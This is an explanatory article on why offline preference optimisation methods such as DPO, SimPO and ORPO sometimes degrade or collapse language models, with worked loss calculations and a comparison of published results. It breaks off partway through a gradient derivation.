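# Why offline preference optimisation collapses on some models

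## What are offline preference optimisation and collapse?

Offline preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each comparison, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked better (the chosen answer) and one marked worse (the rejected answer). The training is "offline" because developers collect all the pairs beforehand and the model writes no new answers while it trains. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, the method that most others modify. SimPO and ORPO, both from 2024, are two of the modifications.

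Offline preference optimisation is attractive mostly because it takes less work than reinforcement learning, the main alternative, in which the model writes new answers throughout training and something has to score them. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, attributes the practical appeal of offline methods to skipping that loop, but notes that fixed pairs offer little direct correction for mistakes in the model's own writing. Developers still use offline methods. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report of an open model family, describes ordinary DPO on a static dataset before a round of online DPO for the 70-billion-parameter model.

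The same recipe can improve one model but lower another's scores or make it repeat one word over and over. Researchers call several of these outcomes "collapse", and all of them involve changes in the probabilities that a model gives to pieces of text.

### Tokens and log-probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A neural network turns the text so far into a long list of numbers called the hidden state. A matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary then turns the hidden state into one score per token, and the softmax function rescales these scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) points out that because this total is fixed, when one answer becomes less likely, others become more likely, and those may be worse.

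The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. This product is very small, so practitioners use its natural logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Log-probabilities are measured in nats, and a fall of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

DPO uses the summed log-probability of an answer's tokens, while SimPO and ORPO use the average per token. Suppose the chosen answer has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of -1.2 nats. A typical token then has a probability of about 0.30, and the whole answer has a log-probability of -120, or a probability of roughly 1 in 10^52. The rejected answer has 50 tokens with an average of -1.0, which gives about 0.37 per token and a total of -50. Totals this low are normal, because any particular long answer is one of an astronomical number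 of possible ones. The rejected answer is 70 nats higher on the sum, mainly because it is shorter, but only 0.2 nats higher on the average.

### From pretraining to preference pairs

Preference training comes late in a model's life. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document a recent open example from end to end. They pretrained their models to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued on 100 billion tokens of selected text, and then trained on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but has had no dedicated training in answering requests. (Even this is a matter of degree. The Olmo team deliberately put some instruction data into the middle stage.)

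Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. It trains the model on example answers, raising their probability token by token. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter "Think" version of Olmo 3 went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples, then DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, then reinforcement learning.

SFT trains a model to imitate good answers but gives it no bad ones to contrast them with. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on chosen answers only and tracked the rejected answers to the same prompts. Both kinds became more probable, and the rejected answers sometimes ended up more probable than the chosen ones. Preference training adds the missing contrast. The older method, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), has two further steps after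 SFT: train a separate reward model to score answers, then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores. DPO combines those two steps into one.

The starting model is the checkpoint from which preference training begins. It may be a base model, an SFT model, or an instruction-tuned model, meaning a public chat model that has already had SFT and perhaps further training. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) note in *SimPO* that it is unclear whether the instruction-tuned checkpoints they used had any training beyond SFT.

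Papers use these names carelessly, especially "base model". In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) use it to mean a model that has only been pretrained. The "Base" setup of Meng and colleagues starts from a model that has already gone through SFT on a set of dialogues. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, by a different Li (2026), the "Base Model" row gives the scores of Qwen 2.5 Instruct, an instruction-tuned family.

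Results for SimPO can seem contradictory if the reader overlooks whether the starting model had been through SFT. Meng and colleagues report that SimPO raised their Mistral "Base" model's score from 8.4% to 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. Li and colleagues ran SimPO on a Llama-2-7B model that had had no SFT, and a reward model scored the trained model's answers above the original model's on only 7% of prompts. When they started from an SFT checkpoint of Llama-3-8B, the figure was 63%. These are different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of SFT, but it means the two papers no longer appear to flatly disagree about SimPO.

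Preference pairs can also be on-policy, written by the model in training or a recent copy of it, or off-policy, written by other models or by people. Offline training can use either. In the original DPO method, the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, writes both answers to each prompt before labelling. When the answers in a public dataset come from a model that isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the reference model on the chosen answers, to reduce the mismatch between it and the model that wrote them.

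Meng and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and had each instruction-tuned starting model generate five answers per prompt. A separate model scored the answers, and the best was labelled chosen and the worst rejected. They describe the resulting data as closer to on-policy, but it cannot stay fully on-policy because the pairs are fixed while the model changes during training.

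### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from comparisons, a method needs some assumption about how comparisons relate to quality. DPO and SimPO use the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical formula for contests. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a numerical quality, the reward $r(x,y)$, and sets the probability that a judge picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ at

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

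where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, single out two assumptions. The first is that preferences are transitive, which real people violate when they pick A over B, B over C, and then C over A. The second is that only the difference between rewards matters, so adding 5 to both rewards, or subtracting 50 from both, leaves the predicted preference unchanged. This is harmless when the rewards are abstract scores. It is more of a concern when a method builds the rewards out of log-probabilities, because both answers can then become much less probable without changing the predicted preference.

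### The three losses

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. DPO's comes from the reinforcement-learning problem it replaces, which is to maximise reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model has moved from the reference model. That problem has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Run backwards, the solution expresses the reward through probabilities: $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry formula the prompt term cancels, and the loss for one pair is

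$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \dfrac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen ("winning") answer, $y_l$ is the rejected ("losing") one, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, assigns to the whole answer. The reference model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\Delta(y)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the margin, and the constant $\beta$, often 0.1, sets its scale. The loss falls as $\Delta(y_w)$ increases relative to $\Delta(y_l)$.

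SimPO removes the reference model. Meng and colleagues argue that DPO optimises the wrong thing, since text generation roughly follows a model's average log-probability, with no reference model involved. In their experiments DPO left the chosen answer ahead on that average in only about half of the training pairs. Their loss uses the average directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

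The length $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\gamma$ is a target margin by which the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected answer's. Meng and colleagues recommend $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. SimPO's $\beta$ can't be compared directly with DPO's much smaller $\beta$, because SimPO's multiplies an average over tokens and DPO's multiplies a sum.

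ORPO also does without a reference model, and without a separate SFT stage. Hong and colleagues apply it straight to pretrained models. The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

$$\text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y \mid x)}, \qquad \log P_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

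$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the usual imitation loss, the negative average log-probability of the chosen answer. $P_\theta$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, around 0.3 in the example, which is much larger than the probability of the whole answer. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.1 for Mistral-7B, 0.2 for Llama-2-7B and 0.25 for Phi-2.

Some later accounts get the ORPO loss wrong. *LLM Post-Training* (2025), another survey, leaves out the SFT term and defines the "odds" as a plain ratio between the two answers' probabilities. This makes ORPO a pure ranking loss, whereas the original is mostly imitation with a light penalty.

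### One pair through all three

At the first training step, the model and its reference copy are identical, so both ratios in DPO's loss equal one and their logarithms are zero. The loss is therefore $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2$, about 0.69, regardless of the lengths and probabilities of the two responses in the pair.

SimPO with $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1$ scores the chosen answer at 2.5 × -1.2 = -3.0 and the rejected answer at 2.5 × -1.0 = -2.5. The chosen answer's score is 0.5 lower, and subtracting the target margin of 1 brings the difference to -1.5. The loss is $-\log \sigma(-1.5)$, which is about 1.70.

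For ORPO with $\lambda = 0.1$, the SFT term is 1.20. The typical token probabilities of 0.301 and 0.368 give odds of 0.431 and 0.582, with a log ratio of -0.30. The odds-ratio term is then 0.85, which is multiplied by $\lambda$, so the total loss is 1.20 + 0.085 = 1.285.

Under a different starting model, the chosen answer in the same pair might have an average of -0.8, while the rejected answer still has -1.0.

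| Loss at the first step | Chosen -1.2, rejected -1.0 | Chosen -0.8, rejected -1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| SimPO | 1.70 | 0.97 |
| ORPO | 1.285 | 0.854 |

So losses without a reference model depend from the start on how probable each answer is under the starting model. This affects training as well as the reported loss, because each pair's influence on a DPO or SimPO update scales with a weight between 0 and 1 that grows as the ranking gets worse. At the first step, that weight is 0.5 for every pair in DPO. In SimPO it is 0.82 for the first starting model above and 0.62 for the second, so the same settings and data train the two models differently.

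DPO also depends on the starting model, because the update passes through that model's parameters and the margins differ from pair to pair after one step. The arithmetic shows only why settings that work for one starting model may not work for another. It does not establish that a missing reference model causes collapse.

### Four outcomes behind one word

The mildest form of failure is a benchmark score below the starting model's. In Li's Qwen 2.5 experiments, SimPO lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 10.69% to 6.90%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 75.82% to 85.82%. The drop at 3B is weak evidence about the quality of the text, because the strict scoring rejected answers in the wrong format. More lenient scoring gave the starting 3B model 62.9%. Li also writes that SFT "collapses" to near the baseline at 7B,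 although it gained 0.6 points there.

Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while the loss also falls. If training on the worked pair lowers the chosen answer's average log-probability per token from -1.2 to -1.3 and the rejected answer's from -1.0 to -1.4, the chosen answer loses 10 nats in total and the rejected one loses 20. DPO's loss with $\beta = 0.1$ falls from 0.69 to 0.31, and SimPO's from 1.70 to 1.14, although the chosen answer is now about 22,000 times less probable. ORPO's loss rises from 1.285 to 1.363 because its SFT term directly penalises the drop in the chosen answer's probability.

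Displacement is often harmless. Razin and colleagues call it benign when the probability moves to answers about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones. In one test, they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" on a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most. A model in that state gives the wrong answer, though it may still write good English.

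In diffuse degradation, probability shifts from sensible tokens and spreads across many unlikely ones, so samples become strings of unrelated words. The clearest case is the Llama-2-7B run with SimPO that won on only 7% of prompts. Just 0.7% of its samples were repetitive or nearly empty, so a standard repetition check would have missed the problem. Li and colleagues detected it by measuring how improbable the new samples were under the original model.

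In generation collapse, the outcome people usually picture, most samples are repetitive, nearly empty or full of one word. Li and colleagues produced it in Llama-2-7B by training it on ranked lists of driving decisions, using a ranking loss much like SimPO's but without the target margin. About 96% of samples degenerated, nearly all into repetitions of the fragment "textt", a token the original model had ranked very low. On unseen lists, the collapsed model still ranked the best answer first 99.5% of the time.

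However, their count of collapsed runs also includes any run in which a single token absorbs most of the lost probability (a vocabulary well), even if the samples have not broken down. In one Llama-2 run with an added SFT term, 71% of the lost probability went to one token, but only 2% of the samples were degenerate.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* uses "collapse" in a different sense from all of these, to mean that the range of answers a model gives has narrowed. This can happen even when every answer is well written.

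## On which models have ORPO, SimPO and DPO failed?

ORPO, SimPO and DPO have each lowered some models' scores and raised those of similar models. Most of the recorded failures are drops on a benchmark, and few papers check whether the model's writing also became incoherent. Papers also use different starting models, training pairs and tests, so it is hard to tell what caused any particular failure. In a March 2026 study, Li tried to hold most of these factors fixed.

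### One recipe at four model sizes

Li built the OXRL framework, in which 51 training algorithms share the same data handling, optimiser and evaluation code, and used it for about 240 training runs. The main comparison covers Qwen 2.5 Instruct at four sizes, with up to eight algorithms at each. The prompts were the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K. The models wrote the answers for the preference pairs themselves ("self-play"), while SFT used GSM8K's reference solutions. Each run made three passes (epochs) through its data, which comes to only about 150 updates, judging by the listed batch sizes.

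| GSM8K accuracy, strict scoring (%) | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

SimPO ranked last of these three methods at the smaller sizes and first at 7B. Li calls this a complete ranking inversion and attributes it to model scale. But SimPO still improved on the starting model at 0.5B and 1.5B, and fell below it only at 3B.

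Under lenient scoring, the 3B starting model's 62.9% drops to 44.3% with SFT, 42.9% with DPO and 40.6% with SimPO. All three methods therefore lower the score by around 20 points, although two of them look like improvements under strict scoring. SimPO is still last, but only about 2 points behind DPO. Something about the whole training recipe seems to have hurt this checkpoint, and SimPO itself accounts for little of the drop.

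Format also matters at 7B. Under lenient scoring, DPO scores 85.0% and SimPO 81.0%, which drops SimPO from first to fourth of the five offline methods Li ran at that size. Li attributes the change in ranking to SimPO teaching the 7B model to format its answers unusually well. It is odd, however, that SimPO's lenient score is almost 5 points below its strict one, since lenient scoring should accept well-formatted answers too. The model may have kept writing after its answer, leading the lenient scorer to pick up a later number.

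Li trained the 7B model only with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The table's results for smaller models come from training all the weights. Li repeated the 3B runs with LoRA to check whether it explained the inversion. SimPO scored 6.90% with either method, and the SFT and DPO scores changed by less than 2 points. This makes LoRA an unlikely explanation, but nobody has trained all the weights of the 7B model to check.

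The random seeds are a bigger problem. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the training examples. Researchers repeat runs with several seeds to see how much the result varies by chance. OXRL failed to pass the seed to PyTorch's data sampler, so the order never changed and supposedly independent runs were identical. For example, three DPO runs at 1.5B all scored 51.18%.

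Li found the bug afterwards and retrained five methods at 1.5B with three working seeds each. SimPO scored between 36.9% and 41.1%, and DPO between 48.2% and 49.6%. The ranges are far apart, so SimPO is reliably worse than DPO at this size. At 3B, there are two DPO runs with the bug fixed, which scored 16.5% and 12.4%, and only one for SimPO, although Li writes that SimPO stays below the starting model "regardless of seed". Li did not repeat the 7B runs after fixing the bug. SimPO's lead over DPO at 7B is 26 of 1,319 test problems, which could easily be luck.

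SimPO's settings were also unusual. Li lists $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of at least 2. The margin in SimPO's loss becomes positive only when the chosen answer's average log-probability exceeds the rejected answer's by more than $\gamma/\beta$ nats per token. This threshold is between 0.12 and 0.8 in Meng and colleagues' four main SimPO runs. In OXRL it is 5, so a typical chosen token would have to be about 150 times as probable as a typical rejected one. Too large a $\gamma$ is known to harm SimPO's output, so OXRL is a poor test of SimPO as its designers use it. But these settings can't fully explain SimPO's failure, since SimPO got the best strict score at 7B with them.

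None of this is generation collapse. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the five 1.5B models that Li tested were within 0.54 points of each other, and SimPO came second with 26.7%, a score that a model stuck on one word could not reach. Li marks only two results in the main comparison as pathological, and both are from CISPO, an online reinforcement-learning method that scored 0.15% at 0.5B and 5.23% at 1.5B.

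### Twenty variants of DPO

Li also trained the 1.5B model with 20 versions of preference optimisation, using five seeds for each. One version was plain DPO, and Li compared the other 19 with it using Welch's t-test, which measures the difference between two averages relative to the variation between runs. Because making 19 comparisons makes a false positive more likely, Li applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. A result therefore counted as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0026.

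Only SimPO's result met the corrected significance threshold, and SimPO did worse than DPO, scoring 38.2% against 49.8% (p < 0.0001). ORPO ranked first with 53.9%, but its p-value of 0.013 missed the corrected threshold, although it would have been significant in a single comparison.

Li goes too far in concluding that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO because changes to the loss gain next to nothing. A measured difference can miss the threshold because there is no real difference or because the test has too few runs to detect one. Li writes that five seeds are enough to detect a difference of 1 point 80% of the time, yet ORPO's lead of 4.1 points did not pass the threshold.

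The sampler bug affects this test too. Twelve of the 20 variants ended with identical losses on all five seeds, so their five runs were probably not independent. Identical models should also get identical scores, because the evaluation always takes the most probable next token, but Li reports some spread between seeds for every variant. These results are hard to reconcile, and the exact p-values deserve little trust. SimPO's deficit still holds, because the gap is nearly the same in the repaired runs. Li did not rerun ORPO, so its first place is less certain.

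Neither ORPO nor SimPO uses a reference model, yet they finished at opposite ends of the ranking. CPO and AlphaPO, which also don't use one, came sixth and nineteenth.

### SimPO and DPO on other starting models

OXRL covers one model family and one narrow task. Meng and colleagues trained four starting models on general chat data. These were two versions each of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, one that they had put through SFT themselves and one public instruction-tuned version. They tuned each method separately and trained for one epoch. They evaluated the results on AlpacaEval 2 and on GSM8K, which has little to do with the training pairs.

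Two further experiments used models from the Tülu 3 family. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on that family's open training recipe, tried several algorithms on an early SFT checkpoint with UltraFeedback pairs. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained the released 8-billion-parameter SFT model on pairs from two weaker models, with chosen answers from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct and rejected answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct.

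| Source | Starting model | Measure | Start | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral-7B, SFT | AlpacaEval 2 | 8.4 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 14.7 |
| | | GSM8K | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 42.2 |
| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 24.5 |
| | | GSM8K | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 36.9 |
| | Llama-3-8B, SFT | AlpacaEval 2 | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 | 12.2 |
| | | GSM8K | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 50.0 |
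| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 28.5 |
| | | GSM8K | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 64.6 |
| *Tulu 3* | Early Tülu 3 SFT | Benchmark average | 55.7 | 55.2 | 51.8 and 52.9 | – |
| *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Average of 11 benchmarks | 57.2 | 63.4 | 62.4 | – |

In experiments by Meng and colleagues, SimPO and DPO both raised the AlpacaEval 2 scores of all four models, but neither raised any model's GSM8K score. The worst case was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which lost 18 or 19 points on GSM8K while its AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 14 or more. Meng and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including the choice of training data, the hyperparameters and a mismatch between the chat format and the test's format. They also suspect that training may have widened the margin between chosen and rejected answers without making the chosen ones more probable. They saw no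 collapse in properly tuned runs, but warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model's output degenerates.

The drop in *Tulu 3* is harder to dismiss than the one in OXRL, because one of its two SimPO runs used $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, well within the recommended range. That run scored 51.8, almost 4 points below the starting model. But two runs are a small hyperparameter search. *Tulu 3* also tried six settings of a DPO variant that averages over tokens, and the scores ranged from 46.8 to 57.3. The best setting beat everything else it tried, and the worst scored lower than SimPO. Changing only the number of epochs, from three to one, raised the variant's score from 53.4 to 57.3.

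*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* tried four combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO, including the one that failed in *Tulu 3*, and gained 5.2 points on average. The two experiments used different checkpoints, preference pairs and benchmarks, so it's unclear which change made the difference. The gain does count against the simple explanation that SimPO is unsuited to this family of models.

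A similar split appears in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024). On Tulu2-13B-SFT, SimPO did over 10% worse than DPO on GSM8K and over 3% worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, SimPO beat DPO on the average of five accuracy benchmarks. The publicly released SimPO checkpoint had the best AlpacaEval 2 score but did much worse on other tests, which the paper calls a "seesaw".

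All of these models had been through SFT or instruction tuning. SimPO's worst known results come from Llama base models.

### SimPO and DPO over five epochs

In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2025) compared their own method, MMPO, with DPO and SimPO, training for longer and tracking the models along the way. MMPO raises the log of a weighted sum of the two answers' probabilities, with an added term that rewards ranking them correctly. The researchers started from SFT versions of SmolLM2 (135 million and 360 million parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 billion) and Llama 3 (8 billion). They trained for five epochs on about 73,500 pairs from UltraFeedback and Orca DPO Pairs, repeating each run with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5.

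The general-ability score is the average accuracy on ten question-answering and reasoning benchmarks. The answer-quality score is the win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 questions against the model's own starting checkpoint, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. A win rate of 50% therefore means no change, unlike in the table above, where the opponent is GPT-4 Turbo.

Najafi and Fyshe report that all three methods can reduce general ability somewhat by the fifth epoch, and that MMPO with $\beta = 0.01$ reduces it the least. SimPO and DPO were very sensitive to $\beta$. The paper plots SimPO's general accuracy at each size but gives no numbers in the discussion, so only the direction of the change is easy to state.

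On the 135M model, SimPO's win rate peaked early at about 40% and then fell to between 14% and 20%. On the 360M model it never rose much above 40%, so the judge preferred both models as they were before SimPO training. On the 1B model, SimPO stayed far below MMPO for every $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.01$, DPO's win rate on the 1B model fell from 47.6% to 12.9%, but on the 360M model the same $\beta$ gave 76.5% after one epoch and 59.2% after five. On the 8B model, DPO reached 65.9%.

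Najafi and Fyshe add that they could not reproduce SimPO's reported advantage over DPO. They may have tested a different method, because the SimPO formula they print uses the summed log-probability without dividing by length. If their code matches the formula, they ran a version that Meng and colleagues had already found to be much worse. On the Mistral SFT model, that version scored 11.9% on AlpacaEval 2, against 21.5% for full SimPO. Najafi and Fyshe's range of $\beta$ is also consistent with using the sum. A $\beta$ of 0.01 would be tiny if applied to the average, but for a 200-token answer, multiplying the sum by 0.01 is the same as multiplying the average by 2.

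They also chose their settings by how often the chosen answer outscored the rejected one on held-out pairs. A model can do well on that measure while its writing is ruined, as the collapsed Llama-2 model in *ECHO* did. The selected learning rates for SimPO were at least 100 times those of Meng and colleagues. Part of that difference is normal, because very small models and LoRA, which the two Llama models used, usually take higher rates. Still, five epochs at such rates is a harsh test, and the results are better evidence about careless tuning than about SimPO under its usual training settings.

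### ORPO's failures are milder

ORPO failed most clearly on GSM8K, where it lowered the scores of both instruction-tuned models in the table. Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 40.5% to 36.9%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 68.7% to 64.6%. Meng and colleagues searched over $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 2 and learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, so these are not results from a single untuned run. ORPO raised the GSM8K scores of the two SFT models by 14 and almost 4 points.

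Meng and colleagues think models trained with ORPO keep their mathematical ability mostly because of its SFT term. That is plausible, but an SFT term doesn't always prevent collapse. RRHF, an older ranking loss that also has one, lowered the Mistral SFT model's GSM8K score from 28.1% to 4.8%.

ORPO also seems to do worse when it starts from a pretrained model, which is how Hong and colleagues intended it to be used. Meng and colleagues mention in a footnote that ORPO gave better results when it started from their SFT checkpoints than from base models, but they give no figures.

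In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) found that a separate SFT stage improved ORPO on Llama 3.1 8B. They first ran ORPO on the base model, searching over learning rates, values of $\lambda$, and one or two epochs. They then gave the same base model an epoch of SFT and ran the preference stage at a much lower learning rate. Both routes used only UltraFeedback, so the SFT stage added no outside data.

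Their preferred version is not quite the original method, though. It drops the SFT term from the loss and adds a $\beta$ that scales the log-odds. They argue that the SFT term may be redundant, because the odds-ratio term already contains it. Writing $P_w$ and $P_l$ for the typical token probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, the odds-ratio term expands to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log P_w - \log(1-P_l) + \log\big[P_w(1-P_l) + P_l(1-P_w)\big].$$

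The first part is the SFT loss, but the last part largely cancels it when both probabilities fall together. Suppose $P_w$ falls from 0.3 to 0.003 and $P_l$ from 0.2 to 0.002. The SFT loss rises by 4.6, but the odds-ratio term rises only from 0.46 to 0.51. So an SFT stage beforehand may give ORPO a better starting model, but without the SFT term, almost nothing in the loss keeps the chosen answer probable during ORPO training.

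The SFT stage does not need to be large. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained seven SFT checkpoints on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 dialogues, and applied each preference method to every checkpoint. With 5–10% of the data, most methods reached at least 95% of their full-data score. Once they had tuned everything, no method clearly beat DPO.

ORPO may be gentle on a model that has had no SFT. Hong and colleagues chose odds over plain probabilities because a ratio of probabilities pushes the rejected answer down too hard when the model has not yet adapted to the data. If $P_w$ is 0.5, a log ratio of 1 nat requires $P_l$ to fall to 0.18 with probabilities but only to 0.27 with odds. They illustrated the difference with 50,000 simulated pairs of probabilities. The advantage fades when both probabilities are small, because odds and probabilities are then almost equal.

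There appears to be no documented controlled case of generation collapse under ORPO, and ORPO worked in a code-infilling experiment in which DPO failed. The AlpacaEval 2 gains rule out a complete breakdown in the four models of Meng and colleagues. The evidence is much weaker for base models. The comparisons report that ORPO's answers were worse than those after SFT, but they do not count how many samples were repetitive or empty.

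## Why can the loss improve while the chosen answer becomes less likely?

DPO and SimPO use the chosen answer's probability only in a comparison with the rejected answer's. If both answers become less probable but the rejected one falls further, the difference grows and the loss improves. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, which neither loss measures.

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) works through the algebra for a simplified model, in which training changes an answer's log-probability by

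$$\Delta(y) = v^\top \phi(x,y) - \log Z_v(x).$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of numbers describing the answer, $v$ holds the trained weights, and $\log Z_v(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when DPO subtracts one answer's $\Delta$ from the other's. It also grows when probability moves from the pair to other answers.

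### A three-token example

Suppose a model has three tokens and each answer is one token long. Each token has an output vector, which is its row in the final matrix, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the hidden state. Training moves the hidden state from (1, 0) to (1, 2).

| Token | Output vector | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
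| Chosen | (1, 0.2) | 1.0 | 42% | 1.4 | 31% |
| Rejected | (1, -0.2) | 1.0 | 42% | 0.6 | 14% |
| Third | (0, 1) | 0.0 | 16% | 2.0 | 56% |

The gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities widens from 0 to 0.8. DPO's loss with $\beta = 0.1$ falls from 0.69 to 0.65, and SimPO's with $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1$ falls from 1.31 to 0.31. In the formula above, the chosen token's score rises by 0.4, but $\log Z$ rises by 0.72, so the token's log-probability falls by 0.32 nats.

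Gradient descent would move the hidden state in this same direction, because the gap widens fastest along the chosen vector minus the rejected vector, which is (0, 0.4). The two vectors are so similar that subtracting them removes almost everything they have in common, and what remains happens to point in the direction of the third token's vector. The third token's score therefore grows five times as fast as the chosen token's. The chosen token's probability rises slightly at first, to about 42.5%, before the third token overtakes it.

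The chosen token's probability rises to 59% if training keeps the hidden state at (1, 0) and changes the output vectors instead. The chosen vector becomes (1.4, 0.2) and the rejected one (0.6, -0.2), which gives the same gap of 0.8. The third token's probability falls to just under 15%. Full training of a real model changes both the hidden states and the output vectors.

### How far the loss lets the chosen answer fall

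*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats et al., 2024) derives which models minimise DPO's loss when no answer appears in more than one pair and every answer has its own adjustable parameter. The loss approaches its minimum as the rejected answers' probabilities go to zero. The chosen answers only need to keep some probability above zero, even one in a billion, so almost all the probability can go to answers that appear nowhere in the training data.

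The constant $\beta$ doesn't prevent this, although DPO's derivation presents it as the setting that keeps the model near the reference. When the data contain one judgement per pair, the best fit under the Bradley–Terry model treats that judgement as certain, which requires an infinite difference in reward. Fisch and colleagues conclude that $\beta$ can slow the approach to such a solution but can't change the solution itself.

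These results show what the loss permits, but not which solution a training run will approach. Models that put nearly all their probability on the chosen answers also minimise the loss. Real networks also share parameters between answers, and training stops long before any probability reaches zero. Fisch and colleagues think their assumptions are closer to practice than they look, because models have billions of parameters and most pairs get only one label. They propose training the model to match the finite reward difference that a separate reward model assigns to each pair. They report that this does about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and better on biased data.

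### When an update lowers the chosen answer

Whether the chosen answer falls in practice depends on how the two answers' gradients interact. An answer's gradient is the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises that answer's log-probability fastest. Call the two gradients $g_w$ and $g_l$. A DPO update on one pair moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, so for a small update

$$\text{change in } \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \;\propto\; \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l,$$

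$$\text{change in } \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \;\propto\; g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2.$$

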